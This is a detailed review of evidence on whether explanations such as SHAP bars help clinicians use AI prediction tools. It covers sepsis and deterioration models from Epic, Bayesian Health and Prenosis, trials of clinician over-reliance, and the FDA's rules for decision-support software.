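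All participants first saw two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. A random half also saw image-based explanations. Without AI, participants' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Change in accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

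With the biased model, the explanations reduced the loss by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They might have undone some of the harm, but even the top of that interval is well below the 11.3 points that clinicians lost. This is the best evidence so far that a common type of explanation does not protect clinicians from a bad model, although the explanations were for chest X-rays, not laboratory results.

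*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested something closer to a biomarker ranking. The researchers asked 220 clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for fictional patients. Five experts had rated each drug for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1). The researchers invented the recommendations and made a third of them wrong.

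Each clinician saw four versions of the advice. One had no explanation. Another had a *placebo* explanation, which said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A third listed four items from the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction. The fourth gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

| Explanation | Average score, correct advice | Average score, wrong advice |
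|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four items from the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without any advice. Their lowest average, 0.262, came when they received wrong advice with the four-item list, and it was significantly below their score without advice. The list therefore did not protect them from wrong advice. They averaged 0.298 with wrong advice alone, but Jacobs and colleagues found no significant difference between the types of explanation, so it remains uncertain whether the list made wrong advice more harmful.

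The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. Across all the cases with a recommendation, they averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone, while the simulated system would have scored 0.667. This pattern is common. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

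### Prescribing for sepsis

The experiment closest to the Sepsis ImmunoScore's display also involved sepsis and a simple list of important features. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients each. Depending on the patient, the doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI, or the AI's dose with the list of features.

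The AI's suggested dose influenced the doctors, but adding an explanation in the form of a list of features made no noticeable difference. The suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour from what doctors prescribed without advice, compared with 85 ml an hour when the explanation was included. The vasopressor dose shifted by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases.

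It is harder to say whether the decisions improved. Doctors do not agree on the correct doses for these patients, so the study measured influence rather than accuracy and can't show whether the list helped doctors tell good suggestions from bad ones.

The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and some complained that the listed features made no physiological sense. Doctors who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely. A vendor's survey showing that doctors find a display useful is therefore weak evidence that the display affects what they prescribe.

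### Four more favourable studies

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 76 dermatologists decided whether 16 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. They first saw the AI's diagnosis alone, then saw the same images with an explanation that named the features dermatologists look for and showed where they were. Average accuracy, with melanomas and moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013). Individual accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

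The explanations always came in the second phase, so some or all of the gain may have come from looking at each lesion twice. A control group that saw the images again without explanations would have shown how much. The explanations were unusually close to medical practice because the AI had learned from features that dermatologists had marked.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger benefit. Eight sleep specialists marked brief disruptions of sleep in overnight recordings. When they used the AI to check scoring they had already finished, a "white-box" version improved their marking of individual events by about 30% over a black-box version. The white box was actually a neural network with post-hoc explanations, and the system also displayed the model's confidence and decision threshold, so the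 explanations may not account for all of the improvement. The result is promising but needs repeating because the study had only eight participants.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases where the AI's advice was correct. It can show that explanations persuade people to accept good advice, but not whether they would do the same for bad advice.

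In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated how far along pregnancies were from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation that compared parts of the image with earlier examples. This further average improvement of 1.4 days was small and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6), and results varied widely around it. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days.

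One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% before seeing explanations to 98% afterwards, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues could not use age, experience or earlier opinions of AI to predict who would benefit. Unlike in the intensive care study, participants who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more, but they gave those opinions afterwards and there were only ten participants.

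### What 23 positive results out of 34 mean

The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* seems much more encouraging. Of 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 (73%) found that explanations increased it. Of 34 that measured decisions, 23 (68%) found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

However, the baseline for decisions could be "no XAI or no AI". A study that compared clinicians using explained AI with clinicians using no AI could therefore count as a success for explanations, even if the improvement came entirely from the prediction.

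In one of the review's examples, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The review lists the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% among the positive results, but the predictions alone accounted for 5.2 of those 6 percentage points, and the extra 0.8 with heatmaps was not statistically significant. Almost a third of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were wrong.

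The review does not sort the 23 positive results by baseline. It describes three studies of heatmaps and similar overlays that clearly compared explained with unexplained AI. One is the neurosurgeon study. In another, 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate with heatmaps and predictions than with predictions alone. In the third, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. None of the three supports the claim that explanations improve decisions, and the review lists the neurosurgeon and breast cancer studies among its eight with a low risk of bias.

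Only six of the 51 studies in the review explicitly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. The review excluded a larger experiment because researchers had designed its explanations by hand. In that experiment, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions, and neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps with numerical details reduced their reliance on incorrect suggestions.

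These figures may not apply to biomarker rankings, because the review excluded models that use only structured records such as laboratory results. They are still a good reason to ask what a vendor compared its "with explanations" group against.

### Why explanations may not help

Even experts sometimes follow a model when it is wrong, which is called *over-reliance*. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones.

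The effect can be much smaller. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, 223 dermatologists gained 3 percentage points in accuracy from correct AI advice and lost 7 from incorrect advice. At those rates, the AI would have to be right more than 70% of the time to improve their overall accuracy.

An explanation could reduce over-reliance by exposing a mistake, or increase it by making the mistake sound reasonable. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* calls the second possibility the "white box paradox". The imaging review reports that the ten clinicians in that study complied with the AI 86% of the time, even in cases where its classifications were deliberately wrong. But that figure alone does not show how often they would have complied without an explanation.

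Confirmation bias can have a similar effect. A physician who already suspects sepsis may notice only the bars that fit and become more confident in a wrong diagnosis, as could happen with the bleeding patient described earlier. Wysocki and colleagues (2022) found signs of confirmation bias in a substantial group of health professionals, although participants generally liked having explanations. The researchers also found greater over-reliance and extra effort.

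Clinicians may also pay little attention to the content of an explanation. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step reasoning was sound and 94.0% when it was flawed. If they had checked the reasoning carefully, they would probably have followed the diagnoses less often when it was flawed. This is only weak evidence, because the two sets of patients were different.

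*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* offers more direct evidence. Physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a mock intensive care unit, with a mannequin to examine and a researcher playing the nurse. According to the imaging review, they did not look at the explanations any more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

Reading an explanation carefully takes time, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Kraft and colleagues found that transparent assistance slowed the sleep specialists down. Explanations did not significantly slow the sonographers, who took 19.6 seconds per image with them and 17.2 without, or the intensive care doctors, who took 83 seconds per patient with them and 79 without. None of these participants had other patients waiting, so an emergency physician might skip an explanation that the participants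 had time to read.

Some designs are meant to make clinicians think before they agree. Both successful safety tests in the imaging review used such designs. One showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 readers similar past cases. Mishra and colleagues describe a related approach, cognitive forcing, which makes advice harder to accept automatically. It reduces over-reliance but requires more effort from the user.

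A sepsis display could have physicians record their own estimate before it shows the score and bars. In the apartment-price experiments, seeing the model's formula no longer made people worse at catching its error if they wrote down an estimate first. The idea is easy to test, though busy physicians might well resent the extra step.

### How large would a decisive experiment have to be?

Suppose clinicians reject 50% of a model's errors when they see only its score, and researchers want to know whether an explanation raises this to 60%. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (80% power), the number of decisions needed in each group is

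n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

Here 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 decisions per group.

Only decisions about the model's errors count towards the 385. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, the radiologists who saw the reasoning made 92 such decisions, and those who saw the plain diagnosis made 120. The study did not find a ten-point improvement, but it was too small to detect one reliably, so it does not rule one out.

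The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent. Several decisions by one clinician are not, because some people are more sceptical than others. To allow for this, researchers multiply n by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of model errors each clinician sees and ρ is the intraclass correlation, in this case the share of the variation that comes from differences between clinicians. If each clinician sees six errors and ρ is 0.1, the requirement rises by half to 578 decisions, or 97 clinicians per group. If the model is right 80% of the time, each of them has to review 30 patients to encounter six errors. Researchers can include more errors than normal, but clinicians may then notice and become unusually suspicious.

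For the ImmunoScore, Prenosis could use the validation patients whose scores were misleading: the seven with sepsis in the low category and the ten without it in the very high category. If every clinician saw all 17, and ρ was again 0.1, the experiment would need about 59 clinicians to see the score with its bars and 59 to see the score alone. Recruiting 118 clinicians is realistic, since Jabbour and colleagues recruited almost four times as many. The clinicians would also have to review patients whose scores were not misleading, to check that the bars didn't make them reject good advice. Seventeen patients cannot represent every way a sepsis score can be misleading, so a second set of cases would be useful.

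## Have products that explain their predictions improved patients' outcomes?

In most of those experiments, clinicians judged written cases, images or simulated patients, so their decisions did not affect any patient's outcome. Hospitals that use prediction models on real patients can count deaths, but they usually introduce the model, its alerts, new staff training and the display explaining its predictions together, so a fall in deaths could come from any of them.

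| Product | Main output | Evidence about patients' outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model, version 2 | Score from 0 to 100, with alerts | Its 2026 validation measured accuracy only |
| Epic's Deterioration Index | Score from 0 to 100, in three colour bands | Deaths fell after 11 hospitals introduced it with automatic calls for help |
| Bayesian Health's TREWS | Flag, with a summary of possible contributing factors | Fewer deaths among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed quickly |
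| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Score, risk category and SHAP bars | No published results found |

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software to hospitals. Its sepsis model runs inside that software and gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

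Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems. The researchers work at universities and health systems, not at Epic. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's alert threshold at the score that caught 60% of its sepsis patients.

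| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients. A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that most alerts are right. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

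Version 1 kept running silently on the same patients, which allowed a direct comparison. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Version 2 did better at every site, although version 1 is easier to interpret. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, version 1 is a regression model with fixed weights, whereas version 2 is a large set of boosted trees.

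This is evidence against assuming that a readable type of model is safe. It is weaker evidence that hospitals need an opaque model, because version 2 also trains on each hospital's own records. A regression or additive model retrained the same way might also have improved, but Wong and colleagues did not test one.

Version 1 had a poor record by then. A 2021 validation, also led by Wong, found that the model caught 33% of sepsis patients and that 12% of its alerts were correct, according to the review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 in outside tests of the model.

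One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors' own decisions. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that version 1 identified high-risk patients 87% of the time overall, 63% of the time on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% of the time on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. These figures are probably AUROCs, in which case 53% is barely better than chance.

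Wong and colleagues ran a similar test on version 2, ignoring all scores after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Version 2 still uses medications and procedures as inputs, but its predictions evidently reflect more than what doctors already think. Its alerts might have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that a computer then used to identify sepsis cases, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. However, the four systems recorded sepsis about as often as before.

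None of this shows whether patients did better. Wong and colleagues did not design the study to measure deaths, and they did not examine whether clinicians saw or used an explanation.

### The Deterioration Index and automatic calls for help

Epic's Deterioration Index estimates the risk that a hospital patient will suddenly get worse from any cause. The Hospitalist describes it as an ordinal logistic regression, which is also a readable type of model, although Epic's version is proprietary.

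The newest study of the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), by Nahass and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026), covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals of the New Jersey system RWJBarnabas Health. When a patient's score passed 60, the software sent a phone notification to the rapid response team, critical care staff who go to patients in trouble on ordinary wards. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software held back notifications for patients already in intensive care and for those with a recent sepsis or rapid response alert.

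Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% before the programme to 18.6% after it. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response visit rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. RWJBarnabas and Rutgers ran both the programme and the evaluation, and the Rutgers account does not name a funder.

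The odds of death were 24% lower before adjustment for how ill the patients were and 18% lower after it, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients. From a starting death rate of 23.1%, an 18% reduction in the odds gives a rate of about 19.8%. That fall of 3.3 percentage points, instead of 4.5, would still be a large benefit.

The reduction in deaths may be too large for the extra visits to explain. The programme added about 12 visits per 100 high-risk stays. About one in four of those visits would have had to save a life to account for the whole reduction. Some patients who would have had a visit anyway probably got it sooner, and other improvements in care over the same years may have helped.

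The high-risk group may also have changed. If newly trained staff measured vital signs more often, scores would have had more chances to pass 60. Some less seriously ill patients would then have joined the group and lowered its death rate. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these possibilities, although Pennic writes that the study "proved" the value of early bedside visits.

The researchers credit the combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic notifications, and do not list an explanation of the score as a factor. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

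An earlier Stanford study, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), used a stronger design. It compared patients whose scores were just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should have been almost equally ill, so the main difference between them was the alert and the joint review by nurses and doctors that went with it. Among 963 such patients, the alert reduced emergencies by 10.4 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 20.1. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund the work.

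The Stanford study counted calls to the rapid response team as emergencies, along with cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care, whereas RWJBarnabas aimed to increase those calls. Fewer calls at Stanford could mean that fewer patients got worse or that ward staff handled more problems themselves.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short*, an Epic spokesperson says the Stanford study showed a 10% reduction in escalations for hospitalised patients. This summary is less precise than the study's result, which is in percentage points and applies to patients near the threshold, who made up about a tenth of those admitted to the four units.

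The article was mainly about a study by Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), which compared six warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven Yale hospitals. The Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.808, lower than the 0.831 for NEWS, a much simpler points score. RWJBarnabas might have done just as well by basing its phone notifications on NEWS, though nobody has tested this.

### TREWS and the alerts that clinicians answered quickly

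Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor grew out of a Johns Hopkins project, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The FDA cleared the company's current device on 30 April 2026 (FDA, 2026). Many earlier AI tools for sepsis had operated without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026).

The device uses 115 inputs and continuously monitors every adult patient, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. When it flags a patient, clinicians can open a summary of clinical factors "potentially contributing" to the flag. The FDA cleared it as substantially equivalent to an older device, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. That clearance doesn't establish that the newer device saves lives, because the FDA authorised the ImmunoScore based on how well it predicted sepsis.

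The claim about saving lives comes from a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues in *Nature Medicine*. It covered nearly 591,000 emergency department encounters at five hospitals between 2018 and 2020. TechNewsLit reports that nearly 7,000 of the patients had sepsis and received antibiotics. Clinicians confirmed about 4,200 of these patients' alerts within three hours and nearly 2,700 later.

After adjustment, deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with prompt confirmation. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the relative reduction as 18.7%. The two figures imply death rates of roughly 14% with prompt confirmation and 18% without it. Among patients whom TREWS also marked as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points, according to Medical Xpress (2022). The same article notes that several authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health.

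All of these patients were in hospitals with TREWS and had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones, not TREWS with ordinary care. Easier cases may also get quicker responses. In this invented example, the speed of the response doesn't affect anyone's chance of dying.

| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Confirmed later | Death rate, fast or slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with obvious sepsis | 800 | 200 | 12% |
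| 1,000 patients with a confusing illness | 400 | 600 | 22% |
| **Deaths** | **184 of 1,200 (15.3%)** | **156 of 800 (19.5%)** | |

The patients with prompt confirmation still die less often, by 4.2 points, because more of them had obvious sepsis. Staffing can have the same effect. A nurse with four patients will answer an alert and notice a drop in blood pressure sooner than a nurse with eight. Freethink makes a similar point about overwhelmed care teams.

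Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between the patients, which should remove some of this bias. But they could adjust only for what was in the records, which may not show how busy a ward was or how puzzling a patient seemed. If staff hurry to the sickest patients, the study would instead underestimate the benefit of a quick response.

These results are even weaker evidence about the explanation's effect. Clinicians in both groups used the same system, so the display cannot account for the difference between the groups. It might have persuaded some clinicians to respond sooner, but the study had no comparison group that received alerts without an explanation.

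*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry et al., 2022) reports that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of TREWS's 31,591 alerts. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023.

Better accuracy probably explains part of the gap. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, though seeing the alert may have influenced their judgment. The developers had also followed clinicians' advice and designed TREWS to alert only after a sign of organ damage appeared. That should reduce false alarms but make some alerts later.

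In Henry and colleagues' interviews, clinicians described working alongside TREWS more than deferring to it. They could come to trust it through experience, validation and expert endorsement, without a deep understanding of machine learning. The interviews suggest that explaining a model in detail is not the only way to gain clinicians' trust, but they cannot show whether the trust in TREWS was well placed.

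### No outcome results for the ImmunoScore

More than two years after the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, no published study appears to show whether patients do better when clinicians use it. The published research tests how well the score predicts outcomes. Watson and colleagues compared it with other ways of predicting sepsis and death. *Evaluation of an FDA-Authorized AI Biomarker of Sepsis to Predict Mortality* (2026), a conference abstract, examines whether repeated scores predict death during a hospital stay. Even if they do, that would not show that acting on the scores prevents deaths.

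Prenosis's planned study of 5,000 patients may provide the first outcome data. The registry entry that Syfrah reproduces lists three main outcomes: sepsis within 24 hours, serious events such as death or the need for a ventilator, and the share of eligible patients who receive a full standard package of sepsis care on time. It also lists total charges and whether hospitals document sepsis diagnoses properly.

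Prenosis is not randomly assigning patients to care with or without the score. If patients receive the care package more often than in the past, the score may be part of the reason, but so may the extra attention that comes with taking part in a study. Until there are results, the company's promise of faster treatment and better outcomes is unproven.

### Accuracy, timing, workflow and explanation

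An alert can help a patient only if the model flags the patient early enough, someone responds, and the response improves the treatment.

The workflow can matter much more than a better model. Suppose 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 600 of them. If staff respond to 13% of the flags, as they did to Epic's alerts at that one health system, at most 78 patients benefit. Raising the model's sensitivity from 60% to the 82% reported for TREWS would increase that maximum to 107, while keeping the weaker model and raising the response rate to 89% would increase it to 534. The calculation mixes figures from different hospitals, and acknowledging an alert is not the same as evaluating a patient.

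The value of early warning is less certain. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* states that each hour of delayed treatment can reduce survival by 8%, while *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* links each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Such estimates usually come from comparing patients treated early with patients treated late, so they can have the same bias as the TREWS study.

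Randomised trials avoid that bias, but they are rare. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, found that only three of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts measured real-world outcomes, and only one of the three was randomised. In that trial, conducted in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% of those receiving standard care. This is good evidence that alerts can speed up treatment, but it does not show that they save lives.

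*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combines 18 studies and finds a 19% lower risk of death with alerts than without. The relative reduction in the TREWS study was almost the same, but the comparisons are different, so the match may be a coincidence. Neither result suggests that alerts need a sophisticated explanation to be useful.

The best evidence on deaths comes from a trial in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that researchers randomly assigned whole units to usual care or to a warning system that analyses nurses' notes as they are written. Mortality was 0.55% in the units with the system and 0.95% in the usual-care units, a difference of one death per 250 patients.

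That model's inputs are records that clinicians make. This can be a weakness, as in the earlier example of an antibiotic order that raised a sepsis score, but it may help here. A nurse who is worried about a patient may check on the patient more often and write more notes, and an alert based on those notes can reach a doctor who would otherwise have missed the nurse's concern.

None of these studies compared clinicians who saw a score with an explanation to clinicians who saw the same score alone, so none can show what the explanation added. The simulated decisions described earlier are still the closest test.

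A hospital could run such a trial by showing all clinicians the same alerts and randomly choosing the wards where they also see the reasons. Detecting a difference in deaths would take many patients. If 10% of flagged patients die when clinicians see only the alert, and the explanation lowers this to 9%, the trial would need about 13,500 flagged patients in each group by the formula used earlier for experiments on clinicians, and more to allow for differences between wards. A smaller trial could measure whether clinicians start treatment sooner and give fewer antibiotics to patients without sepsis.

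### Should a clinician rely on validation or on an explanation?

A clinician can use a well-tested tool safely without knowing how it works. Nurses act on a blood analyser's results every day, though few could describe its chemistry. They need to know how often the result is wrong and what to do next. A clinician at Emory who knows that about one in four flagged patients has sepsis can decide to examine the patient before ordering antibiotics. A list of contributing factors would not supply that number. The case of Epic's sepsis model supports this view, because outside researchers exposed version 1's failures by comparing its scores with patients' outcomes.

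The usual reply is that validation measures past performance, often at other sites. Version 2's results differed across the four health systems, and a hospital's laboratory, patients or record-keeping can change after the test. An explanation might reveal a local problem sooner.

Suppose a laboratory changes the units it reports creatinine in, so that a normal result of 1 arrives as 88, and the software fails to convert it. Patients with healthy kidneys would suddenly get high scores, with creatinine shown as the main reason. A nurse looking at the display could see during the first shift that something was wrong, whereas a yearly validation might not find the error for months.

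This advantage is real but covers only some failures. A model that monitors every patient shows staff its reasons mainly when it raises an alert, so when it misses a patient, staff have no alert to open. Version 1's most serious fault was missing two-thirds of sepsis patients. If laboratory results stopped arriving and the software filled the gap with normal values, scores would fall, alerts would become rarer, and staff might simply think the wards were quieter.

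Validation can reveal the patients a model misses, and Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital do its own. For a model that catches about 60% of cases, estimating that percentage to within 5 points takes about 370 patients with sepsis. At the rates in their study, Emory's six hospitals would treat that many in less than two weeks, and Oregon's single hospital in nearly three months. A small hospital could need much longer, so it would have more reason to share data with others.

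Between validations, a daily count of the creatinine results that reach the model, and of those that fall outside the usual range, would catch both laboratory faults described above. This check would work equally well whether or not the model explains its scores.

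## What does the law require a vendor to explain or prove?

Hospitals can run those checks by choice, but vendors also have legal duties, and in the United States an explanation can reduce them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. A vendor whose product qualifies doesn't have to show the FDA that it works. The software must meet four conditions:

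- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports health professionals, not patients, with recommendations.
- Its purpose is to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

This last condition, the *independent-review criterion*, depends on what the vendor intends the software to do. The statute does not require evidence that clinicians actually review the basis for the software's recommendations, or that they catch more errors when they do.

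### Would a SHAP list be enough?

FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. The guidance describes how the agency interprets the statute and is not itself binding.

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that a vendor state the product's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. The vendor should also describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. Only one recommendation concerns the individual patient, which is that the output should give relevant information about that patient, including any missing or unexpected values.

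In one of the FDA's examples, software lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a practice guideline. A doctor can read the guideline's reasoning and disagree with it, whereas a SHAP bar comes with no such document to check.

Another example, closer to a biomarker ranking, is software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA considers it a device because the vendor does not adequately disclose the inputs, gives too little detail about the training and validation data, and does not show the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A SHAP list would supply the key variables and, if complete, the names of the inputs. It would not describe the training or validation data, so it would not satisfy the guidance by itself.

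A SHAP list with good documentation might be enough for a decision that isn't urgent. The guidance doesn't mention SHAP, and the FDA also expects the intended user to be able to understand the basis for a recommendation. SHAP charts could fall short of this, since they confused some of Haas and colleagues' participants. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to determine whether their software meets the criterion.

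### Urgent decisions and risk scores

A better explanation does not help sepsis software qualify for the exemption. According to the FDA, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. Its examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a clinician.

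The FDA now treats less urgent risk scores more leniently. In 2022, an expert told MedTech Dive that the FDA's guidance at the time had made clear that a risk score was still a device. The current guidance distinguishes between scores, largely by how soon the clinician has to act.

| What the software predicts | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
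| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, from the same inputs | Device |
| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Death in hospital, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from data such as daily heart rate and blood pressure | Device |

The two lenient entries still have to meet the independent-review criterion, so a vendor has the most to gain from an explanation in these cases. A 30-day readmission score like ClosedLoop's is harder to classify because it is less urgent than a sepsis alarm but resembles the heart failure example. Its inputs also include past medical costs, and the FDA expects accepted sources to support the relevance of each input to patient care.

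The FDA reasons that clinicians who have time to review the basis for a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. The experiments on clinicians' decisions give some reason to doubt this. Jabbour and colleagues' participants were not handling an emergency, yet explanations did not protect them from being misled by a biased model.

The FDA may not enforce its guidance evenly. *FDA Product Code SAK*, an entry in a database of device clearances, lists only two products in the FDA's category for sepsis software, made by Prenosis and Bayesian Health. Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of hospitals use, is not in that category, although it sends alerts much like those in the FDA's example. Epic is not necessarily breaking the law, because the guidance isn't binding and nobody has tested the question in court.

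### The special controls for sepsis software

When the FDA authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, it created a category for similar products, at 21 CFR 880.6316. Products in this category are Class II devices, which must meet specific safeguards, called special controls, as well as the general rules for all devices. The category has seven special controls, which also apply to later products such as Bayesian Health's.

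| Special control | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| Clinical performance | Test the device on representative patients whose data played no part in training, compare its results with a justified diagnosis, and report results by site and subgroup |
| Non-clinical performance | Test how outputs respond to altered and missing inputs, and show that a higher risk score means a higher risk |
| Software | Provide verification, validation and an analysis of hazards |
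| Human factors | Show that intended users can operate the device safely and interpret its results correctly in the setting where they will use it |
| Display | Present outputs with the information needed to interpret them |
| Labeling | Describe the data, validation results, inputs, outputs and situations where the device may perform poorly, and warn against relying on it alone or using it to monitor treatment |
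| Monitoring after sale | Assess real-world performance regularly, look for the causes of any change, and have procedures for telling users how the device currently performs |

None of these controls mentions explanations, SHAP or rankings, so a company could meet all seven with a score alone. If it adds bars, several controls plausibly cover them. The bars are outputs, so they should be reproducible when inputs change, and users should be able to interpret them. Prenosis addressed the first point with a noise test and the second with a study of 30 clinicians. Software verification should catch a programming error such as swapped labels, but the order does not specify how to check a ranking.

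The rule on risk scores requires *monotonicity*, meaning that risk rises with the score, but not calibration. A device could therefore comply even if a score of 50 meant a 30% risk, provided that its labeling explained how to read the score.

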